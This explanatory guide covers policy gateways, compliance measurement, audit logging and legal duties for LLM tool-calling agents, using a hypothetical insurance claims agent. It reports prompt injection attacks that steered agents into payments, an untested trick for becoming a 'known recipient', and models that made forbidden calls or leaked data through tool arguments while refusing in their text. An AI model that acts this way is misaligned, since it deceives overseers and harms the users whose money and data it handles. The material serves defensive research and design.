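Translating a manual by hand takes time, and someone has to repeat the work whenever the manual changes. Yu and colleagues' program, NOMOS, does most of it automatically:

1. Ordinary software splits the written policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to tools and to conditions from a fixed list, such as "the user has confirmed". It does this five times, and a majority vote later decides which results to keep.
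3. Ordinary software compares each candidate rule with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects rules that can't work.
4. The program writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

People still have to list the conditions and record which tools can satisfy each one and which arguments it reads. At run time, the gateway accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that someone has approved a payment.

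Yu and colleagues used the policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The third step was essential. The shop's policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. The insurer would have the same problem if "read the member's file before doing anything else" became a rule that also blocked `read_record`.

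| Defect in the model's draft | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the user's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools, and the software can't narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
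| Total | 29 | 7 |

After the program had also merged duplicates and dropped minority results, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate run without the checks or the vote, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so the checks are still needed with a better model.

A rule can pass all these checks and still do the opposite of what the policy requires. Under a telephone company's policy, the agent had to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The draft rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they make sense. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. The insurer could test its own rules the same way on last year's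 claims.

### What the compiled rules left open

To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues wrote a second set of rules by hand and applied it to the agent's changes to bookings and orders. The agent ran on a small open model with 26 billion parameters.

| | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke a rule | 66.3% of 353 | 2.6% of 116 |
| Shop: changes that broke a rule | 30.8% of 611 | 6.9% of 582 |
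| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, although the airline agent became significantly more likely to complete a task several times in a row. The reduction in violations is large, at least for the clauses that the hand-written rules cover. The developers ran the test themselves and their code is private, so outsiders can check the rules and the scoring but can't repeat the translation.

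In the shop, 26 of the 40 remaining violations broke clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. Of these, 21 broke the clauses on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself, and 5 broke the clause on looking up the order first. Most of the other 14 happened because the rule on confirmations didn't cover changes to a customer's address.

The hand-written rules had gaps too. At first they lacked working versions of the two clauses on refunds and exchanges, and the shop's violation rate with the gateway was 3.3%. After Yu and colleagues added working versions of these clauses, the rate rose to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour was the same. A low violation rate can therefore mean that the rules used to measure it are incomplete.

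Unclear wording in the policy had an even larger effect. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but doesn't say whether one yes can cover a list of several changes. If each change needs its own confirmation, 66.3% of the undefended agent's changes broke a rule, compared with 36.8% if one yes covers the whole list. The insurer would face the same question if a second handler approved ten claims with one click. The people responsible for the manual have to decide this, because no translation method can supply a decision they haven't made.

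The gateway also lacked facts it needed in a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, for which Yu and colleagues wrote the policy themselves. One clause forbids any change the user didn't ask for. The gateway can't check this directly, so it counts a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or had dealt with them before. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 attacks, but in 8 of them the injected text led the agent to pay someone in the user's payment history, and the rule allowed it.

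Yu and colleagues also describe an attack they didn't test. If the history includes incoming payments, an attacker could become a known recipient by sending the user a small sum. The insurer should ask who can change each fact its rules rely on.

### What a proof establishes

Formal methods can give stronger assurance than a test, but only about part of the path from the manual to the decision. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, rely on a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. As Yu and colleagues describe the design, a language model helps people translate the policy into logical constraints, and the solver checks every call against them. The insurer's clause could become

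total > 300 → (approved or urgent).

A payment of 480 euros with no approval and no urgency can't satisfy the constraint, so the system blocks the call. If all the values are known, an ordinary rule gives the same answer. A solver is more useful for questions about many calls at once, such as whether any sequence of permitted payments could exceed the limit.

Suppose the solver proves that the gateway never allows a total above 300 euros unless `approved` or `urgent` is true. The proof would still hold if the model had set `urgent` because of a sentence in a letter, or if the manual's limit applied to the sum claimed instead of the sum paid.

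The same limit applies when software writes the proof. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns each policy clause into a formal specification, then writes a program that checks the rule and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof guards against programming errors, but if the model misreads the clause, it can still produce a valid proof for the wrong rule. Someone therefore has to compare the specification with the original clause.

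*MANTRA* addresses this mismatch by comparing two formal versions of the requirements. A solver searches for a sequence of calls on which they conflict, and a person or program can then work out which version is wrong. This method can't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

Generated and hand-written rules can contain the same mistake. The airline's policy says that basic economy flights can't be modified, but another clause lets these passengers change their cabin. NOMOS produced a rule that blocked both kinds of change, and Yu and colleagues' hand-written rule had the same error, so the two sets agreed. The mistake was discovered only when another language model compared the blocked calls with the full policy. That model had been unreliable in an earlier audit. It disagreed with the hand-written rules 77 times on clauses they covered, and the records showed that it had the facts wrong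 in 30 of these cases.

Even specialists in formalising policies make such errors. *Soteria* (2026), which combines proofs about an agent's plan with checks during execution, reports that formalising the policy documents took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. While auditing the results, its developers had to correct some mistranslated rules and add missing ones. A few hours is not long, but the insurer should plan for the audit as well as the translation.

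### What stricter rules cost

Closing a gap usually means blocking or escalating more calls, some of which are legitimate. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, measured this trade-off for a permission layer they call Policy-First Tooling. Scripts replayed recorded sequences of tool calls, such as editing files or running commands, without using a language model, and the test software made about 20% of the eligible calls unsafe. Sigdel and Baral ran each combination of five task sets, five strictness levels and three levels of simulated faults three times, for a total of 225 runs, or 45 per strictness level.

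| Rules in force | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Argument types and formats | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| As above, plus allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| As above, plus limits on argument values, number of calls and cost | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| As above, plus approvals and removal of secrets from output | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

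The fourth row shows both the main benefit and the main cost. It combines rules on single calls with budgets, which are rules that take earlier calls into account, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The budgets did limit runaway repetition. The scripts made 3.8 times as many calls as necessary without rules, compared with 1.7 times at this level. Completed tasks fell from 6 to 3 out of 45 when the final step added approvals, but neither this drop nor the increase in blocked calls is statistically significant.

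The insurer would probably see lower costs than these, because a replayed script can't look for another way after a refusal, whereas an agent can ask for the missing approval and try again. Yu and colleagues' agents did this, which helps explain why their gateway didn't significantly reduce the number of airline and shop tasks they completed.

How much a rule hinders legitimate work also depends on whether it fits that work. Yu and colleagues tried a rule on AgentDojo's chat tasks that let the agent write only to people and channels the user had named. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on names and links it finds in messages. With no attack under way, the share of tasks it completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The insurer's 300-euro limit would block few tasks completely, but it would take up a second handler's time on every larger claim that isn't urgent. The insurer can estimate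 this extra work in advance by counting how many of last year's claims exceeded the limit.

### Measuring compliance on actions

A model may attempt a forbidden call and then refuse in its text, so the insurer has to measure compliance by the agent's actions. In 17,420 usable runs, Cartagena and Teixeira found that how often this happens depends on the model and the prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 runs with a manipulative or forbidden request, and in 211 of these (79.3%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. When the prompt told the models to check authorisation first, the share ranged from 1.0% to 31.3% across the six models.

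Some models may have made the call, seen the data and only then decided to refuse. That would be better than passing the data on, but the call had already broken the rule. In other cases, GPT-5.2 blanked out personal data in its text but included the real values in its tool call arguments.

A model may also leave it to the gateway to decide whether a call is allowed. In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and resolved not to help, but then tried to read four passwords and access keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The gateway blocked the calls. If nobody had turned the relevant policy clause into a gateway rule, neither the model nor the gateway would have enforced it.

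Counting forbidden calls can mislead too, because an agent that makes no tool calls also makes no forbidden ones. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the manipulative runs, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%.

Yu and colleagues deal with this by measuring the share of tasks an agent completes without breaking any hand-written rules. In the shop, this share rose from 41.0% to 47.8% with the gateway, even though the overall share of completed tasks fell slightly. The improvement almost disappears if one confirmation may cover several changes, so even this measure depends on how one reads the policy.

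The insurer could apply a similar measure to its own log. Someone who didn't write the gateway's rules would turn the manual into a second set of rules, apply it to the payments that went through, and count the claims that the agent settled correctly and within those rules. A person would also have to check a sample of claims against the manual, in case both sets contain the same mistake. For urgent cases, that person needs the letter and the handler's reason for setting the flag, because a log that records only the claim number, the amount and the word "urgent" can't show whether the exception applied.

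## Legal duties that checking tool calls cannot meet

Even if the insurer's rules fully match its manual, the gateway only checks calls that an agent proposes, so it can enforce a ban but not a duty to act. An agent that makes no calls all day breaks no rule, yet the insurer may be legally required to notify a member and report to a data protection authority.

A duty with a deadline has the form

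for every triggering event at time *t*, the required act happens no later than *t* + *d*,

where *d* is the time allowed.

The gateway can't explain a decision either. If Anna claims 480 euros and the agent pays 180, she may ask why. For some fully automated decisions with significant effects, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The gateway's log shows which rule permitted the payment, but the reason for the amount is in the contract and the invoice, which the gateway never received.

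### The same read for two purposes

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. The data minimisation principle also requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

Suppose Petra asks the agent to settle Anna's dental claim, and the agent opens Anna's file. This read is necessary to settle the claim. A week later Petra, who has met Anna socially, asks the agent what else Anna has had treated. The agent makes the same call, again on Petra's authority. The second read is unlawful, but the gateway receives the same principal, action, resource and arguments both times, so any rule based on these inputs returns the same decision.

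In the US, the "minimum necessary" standard under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) similarly requires insurers and clinics to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to what the intended purpose needs. The standard applies when an insurer requests a patient's file to pay a claim, but not when a doctor requests the same file to treat the patient. A clinic may therefore send a patient's whole history to another clinic for treatment, but a claims agent checking a single invoice should receive much less.

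The defence is to record the purpose with the request and pass it to the gateway as part of the context. The insurer can then decide in advance which fields `read_record` returns for each purpose:

| Recorded purpose | Fields returned |
|---|---|
| Settle a claim | the treatment claimed, the contract's limit for it, earlier payments for the same treatment |
| Change an address | name and contact details |
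| Answer a question about a payment | claim number, amount and date |

The purpose, like the flag for urgent cases, has to come from a source the model can't write to, such as the website form a member used or the task a handler selected.

A person can still state a false purpose. If Anna has an open claim, Petra can select "settle a claim" and read about that treatment out of curiosity. But her stated purpose is now on record, and a reviewer can look for reads that weren't followed by any work on the claim. Recording the purpose also doesn't control what happens to the data after the read. Labels that follow the data, as in FIDES, can do that.

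Some purposes need a legal judgement before an engineer can write a rule for them. If the insurer wants to use old claims to price a new dental policy, someone first has to decide whether the law permits that reuse.

### Confidential mail in Copilot

A bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, shows how permission to read differs from permission to process. Organisations can label emails as confidential and set data loss prevention (DLP) policies that stop Copilot from using them. In February 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the bug, which let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails despite these policies.

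Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* names a code error as the cause and quotes a service notice in which Microsoft admits that Copilot processed confidential emails incorrectly. The error affected the folders for sent emails and drafts. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, although a sent reply often contains the message it answers. Microsoft identified the bug on 21 January, though the processing may have begun earlier, and has since deployed a fix.

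Microsoft stressed that nobody had seen data they weren't already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), a post on a little-known website. If so, the access controls worked, because Copilot summarised only emails that the user could already open. But the separate restriction on what Copilot could process failed, so the case is a documented breach of the customers' own policies. Whether any customer also broke data protection law depends on what the emails contained and why Copilot processed them.

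Unlike most of the failures in the claims example, this one came from faulty software, so better rules wouldn't have prevented it. Testing could have found it, but only in folders other than the inbox. An organisation can put a labelled test message in every folder and ask the assistant to summarise each one, then repeat the test after every update.

### Acts that nobody proposed

Suppose a hidden instruction leads the claims agent to read Ben's diagnoses and email them to Anna. Anna writes to the insurer on Tuesday to say that she has received a stranger's medical data. The agent reads her letter, files it as a general complaint and sends an apology. Every call the agent has made is within the rules, and nobody at the insurer knows that a data breach has occurred.

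Several deadlines may now be running:

| Law | Required act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | report the breach to the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | inform the people affected if the risk to them is high | without undue delay |
| HIPAA, for a US insurer | inform the people affected | without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |

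Under HIPAA, the period also begins if the insurer would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence, so a misfiled letter can start it. The GDPR refers to awareness, but it would be a weak excuse for an insurer to argue that only its software had read Anna's letter. When the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, entered into force in July 2026, EU legislators were still negotiating separate proposals to amend the GDPR, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

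The defence against omitted acts is a scheduled check, a program that runs at fixed times and compares what should have happened with what did. It must not depend on the agent to start it. In a plain notation, the insurer's could look like this:

```
every hour, for each letter in the post register
  alert the team leader
    if the letter has no recorded outcome after 24 hours
  alert the data protection officer
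    if the letter is marked "possible breach"
    and the officer has recorded no decision after 12 hours
```

The program can test the first condition without understanding the letter. The post room's scanner numbers each letter, and the program only has to check that every number has an outcome. This check would also expose an injected instruction that makes the agent treat the rest of the morning's post as finished.

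The second condition works only if someone has marked the letter. The agent recorded an outcome for Anna's letter (a complaint with an apology), so neither condition would raise an alert. The insurer therefore needs another way to find such cases. A person could read a sample of the letters the agent closed without a payment. Another program could search outgoing emails for the names or member numbers of people other than the recipient.

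A scheduled check can remind the data protection officer to file the report, but she has to write it. Article 33 requires the report to describe the likely consequences of the breach and, where possible, the approximate number of people and records involved. She can't tell whether the agent sent Ben's diagnoses to one person or to forty unless she knows what it read before it sent each email.

### When the AI Act covers an insurer's agent

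The AI Act adds duties, mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. In insurance, these are systems for assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, according to *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector*, a summary by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. Claims management isn't among them. In its examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services* excludes systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid or determine the amount to pay.

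The claims agent of a private insurer is therefore probably not high-risk as long as it only handles claims. Two changes could alter that:

- If the insurer also intended the agent to estimate members' future costs and set their premiums, the agent would be doing risk assessment and pricing.
- If the insurer ran a public health scheme, the agent might decide on benefits on behalf of a public authority. Statewatch's *Annex I* gives the wording of this category, which covers eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare.

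In the public case, whether the system counts as high-risk depends on its exact task. The European Commission counts a system as high-risk if it flags applications for sickness benefits as possibly fraudulent, even though a person then investigates them. A system that only summarises medical reports for a case handler is exempt as performing a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Surapani and colleagues note that a system that profiles people can never use this exemption.

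This classification isn't final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) still expects the authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

The duties on oversight and records were due to apply to these insurance systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, postponed them:

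| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the categories listed in Annex III, including insurance pricing and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on the relevant date | only once their design changes significantly |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

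The Omnibus changed the dates when these duties apply, but not the duties. Articles 12, 14 and 26, on records, oversight and the duties of organisations that use AI, are missing from the list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies shouldn't plan for a further delay, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready. An insurer shouldn't rely on the exception for existing systems either, because companies often replace an agent's model or add tools, and either step might count as a significant change.

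The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use a high-risk system from Annex III to tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. If an organisation finds a serious incident, it must immediately inform the system's provider and then the authorities. An insurer that develops an agent for its own use is normally also the provider, so it must meet the design duties as well.

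Legal 500 notes that, since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are interacting with an AI system. This duty applies even if the system is not high-risk. If members can chat with the claims agent, the insurer can put a notice in the chat window itself rather than rely on the model to mention it.

### Oversight that can change the outcome

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

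- understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when something goes wrong,
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output,
- stop the system in a safe state.

A gateway helps most with the last two. It can hold a payment until a handler decides, and it can stop the agent by denying all further calls. But denying calls cannot reverse a payment that has reached a member's bank account. Stopping the agent abruptly can also leave a paid claim with no note in the file, and a handler may then pay it again. A safe stop would let the agent finish the note, or give a handler a list of the unfinished cases.

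The other abilities depend on people. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of the research institute ZEW warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. He adds that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result. Reviewers wrongly approve even more when they are tired. An approval button therefore shows that a person could have intervened, but not that the oversight was effective.

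According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, evidence of oversight should include a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. For the claims agent, the trigger could be two disputed payments for the same treatment in one week, and the named reviewer would need the authority to switch off `pay_claim` without asking her manager.

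The Act requires human oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It doesn't require a person to approve each payment, and only certain biometric systems need confirmation by two people. For payments that the agent makes alone, the insurer can have a reviewer check a random sample afterwards. If 1% of the payments are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them, by the same formula as for an attacker's repeated attempts. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, she has to check about 600 payments for the same chance of finding one. Like a handler who approves a payment, she needs the original letter, invoice and contract, not just the agent's note.

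The sample should include payments that handlers approved and claims that the agent refused or left unpaid. Test cases with known errors can measure how often these reviewers and the handlers catch errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 such cases, their true detection rate probably lies between 59% and 87%.

### A record that answers five questions

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that others can trace what happened. Under Article 26, organisations must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Financial institutions that have to document their internal governance under EU financial law must keep the logs with that documentation. Neither article prescribes a gateway or a particular kind of log, and Surapani and colleagues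 write that the Act sets outcomes but leaves the choice of architecture open.

The GDPR's principle of accountability gives the insurer a reason to keep good records even if its agent isn't high-risk, because an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it follows Article 5. Suppose the gateway logs calls under the service account that the agent's software uses:

```
09:42:10   svc-claims   pay_claim   7731   480   ALLOW
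```

In June, the insurer discovers that this payment was 300 euros too high. The entry answers few of the questions an investigator would ask:

| Question | What the entry shows | What a full record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | nothing, since all handlers share the account | the handler's identifier, her session, her request and its purpose |
| Which agent acted? | only that some program used the account | the agent's identifier and the versions of its software and model |
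| Under which rule version? | only that a rule allowed the call | the version of the policy, the rule that matched and the facts it used |
| On what input? | nothing beyond the arguments | references to the letter, the invoice and the fields the agent had read |
| With whose approval? | nothing | the approver, the time and what the screen showed, or the rule that made approval unnecessary |

Petra may have mistyped the amount, a hidden line in the letter may have changed it, or the contract data may have been out of date. The entry fits all three explanations. A full record would let the investigator compare Petra's request with the letter and the contract. It would also show whether the limit of 300 euros was already in force that morning, which the investigator can't tell from the current rules if they have changed since.

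Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider these more dangerous than calls without valid credentials, because they look legitimate. Tokens that name both the user and the agent help, but only if each program passes the names on and logs them. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends sending the agent's identity and the original user's context through the whole authorisation chain.

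The gateway can't get the whole record from a tool call. It can record the rule and the decision, while the agent's software can record which letter it gave the model, and the payment service can record whether the money left. Each may keep its own log with its own clock, but a shared request number lets an investigator match the entries. Agents have to include that number when they pass work to one another, because agents along the way may discard or shorten the original task, as Surapani and colleagues warn.

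Even a complete list of inputs doesn't show which of them caused the payment. *PCAS*, a system that Surapani and colleagues describe, keeps a graph of the earlier steps and data that each step depended on, so an investigator can trace a payment back to a document. The graph shows what could have influenced the model, but not how much influence each input had.

A full record creates its own privacy problem, since it can gather diagnoses from thousands of files in one place. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who may read them and recording risky actions in more detail than harmless ones. The insurer can also leave each letter in the claims file and record only a reference to it and a hash of its contents. If someone later changes the letter, it will no longer match the hash. This protects whole documents but not a single diagnosis code, because anyone could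 compute the hashes of all the codes and see which one matches.

Retention needs testing too. IAPP notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The insurer could pick a payment from five months ago and ask a colleague to answer the five questions from the records alone.

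### What a hash chain proves

Microsoft's toolkit keeps an append-only log of every attempted tool call, the gateway's decision and the result, and links the entries in a hash chain. If *r*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Each entry's hash depends on that entry and on the previous hash. If someone changes the amount in entry 500 from 480 to 180 euros, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash can recompute the chain and detect the change.

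The copy has to be somewhere the insurer's administrators can't alter it. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the log could change entry 500 and recompute all later hashes, and the new chain would look consistent. The intruder could also remove the last hundred entries. Storing a copy with an outside service every hour limits such tampering to entries from the past hour.

A hash chain proves that the stored entries haven't changed since someone secured the latest hash, but not that they were true when written. If a sentence in a letter led the model to write "confirmed by telephone" in a note when no call took place, the chain preserves the false entry. The chain also can't reveal a payment that bypassed the gateway and never entered the log, though the insurer can find it by comparing the log with the payment system's ledger. The log doesn't detect harmful combinations of calls by itself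 either. In April 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that its toolkit didn't yet connect individually allowed calls in a sequence.

With digital signatures, the insurer can show which key holder delegated which task, provided the handler's key signs the request and each agent signs what it passes on. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof of intent, which would show that a person understood and wanted the particular result. Petra's signature on "work through the morning's letters" shows that someone with her key made that request, but not that she wanted to pay 480 euros on claim 7731. According to Surapani and colleagues, further cryptography could not show that either. The insurer would need Petra to confirm the payment itself, or proof that the payment necessarily falls within her original request.
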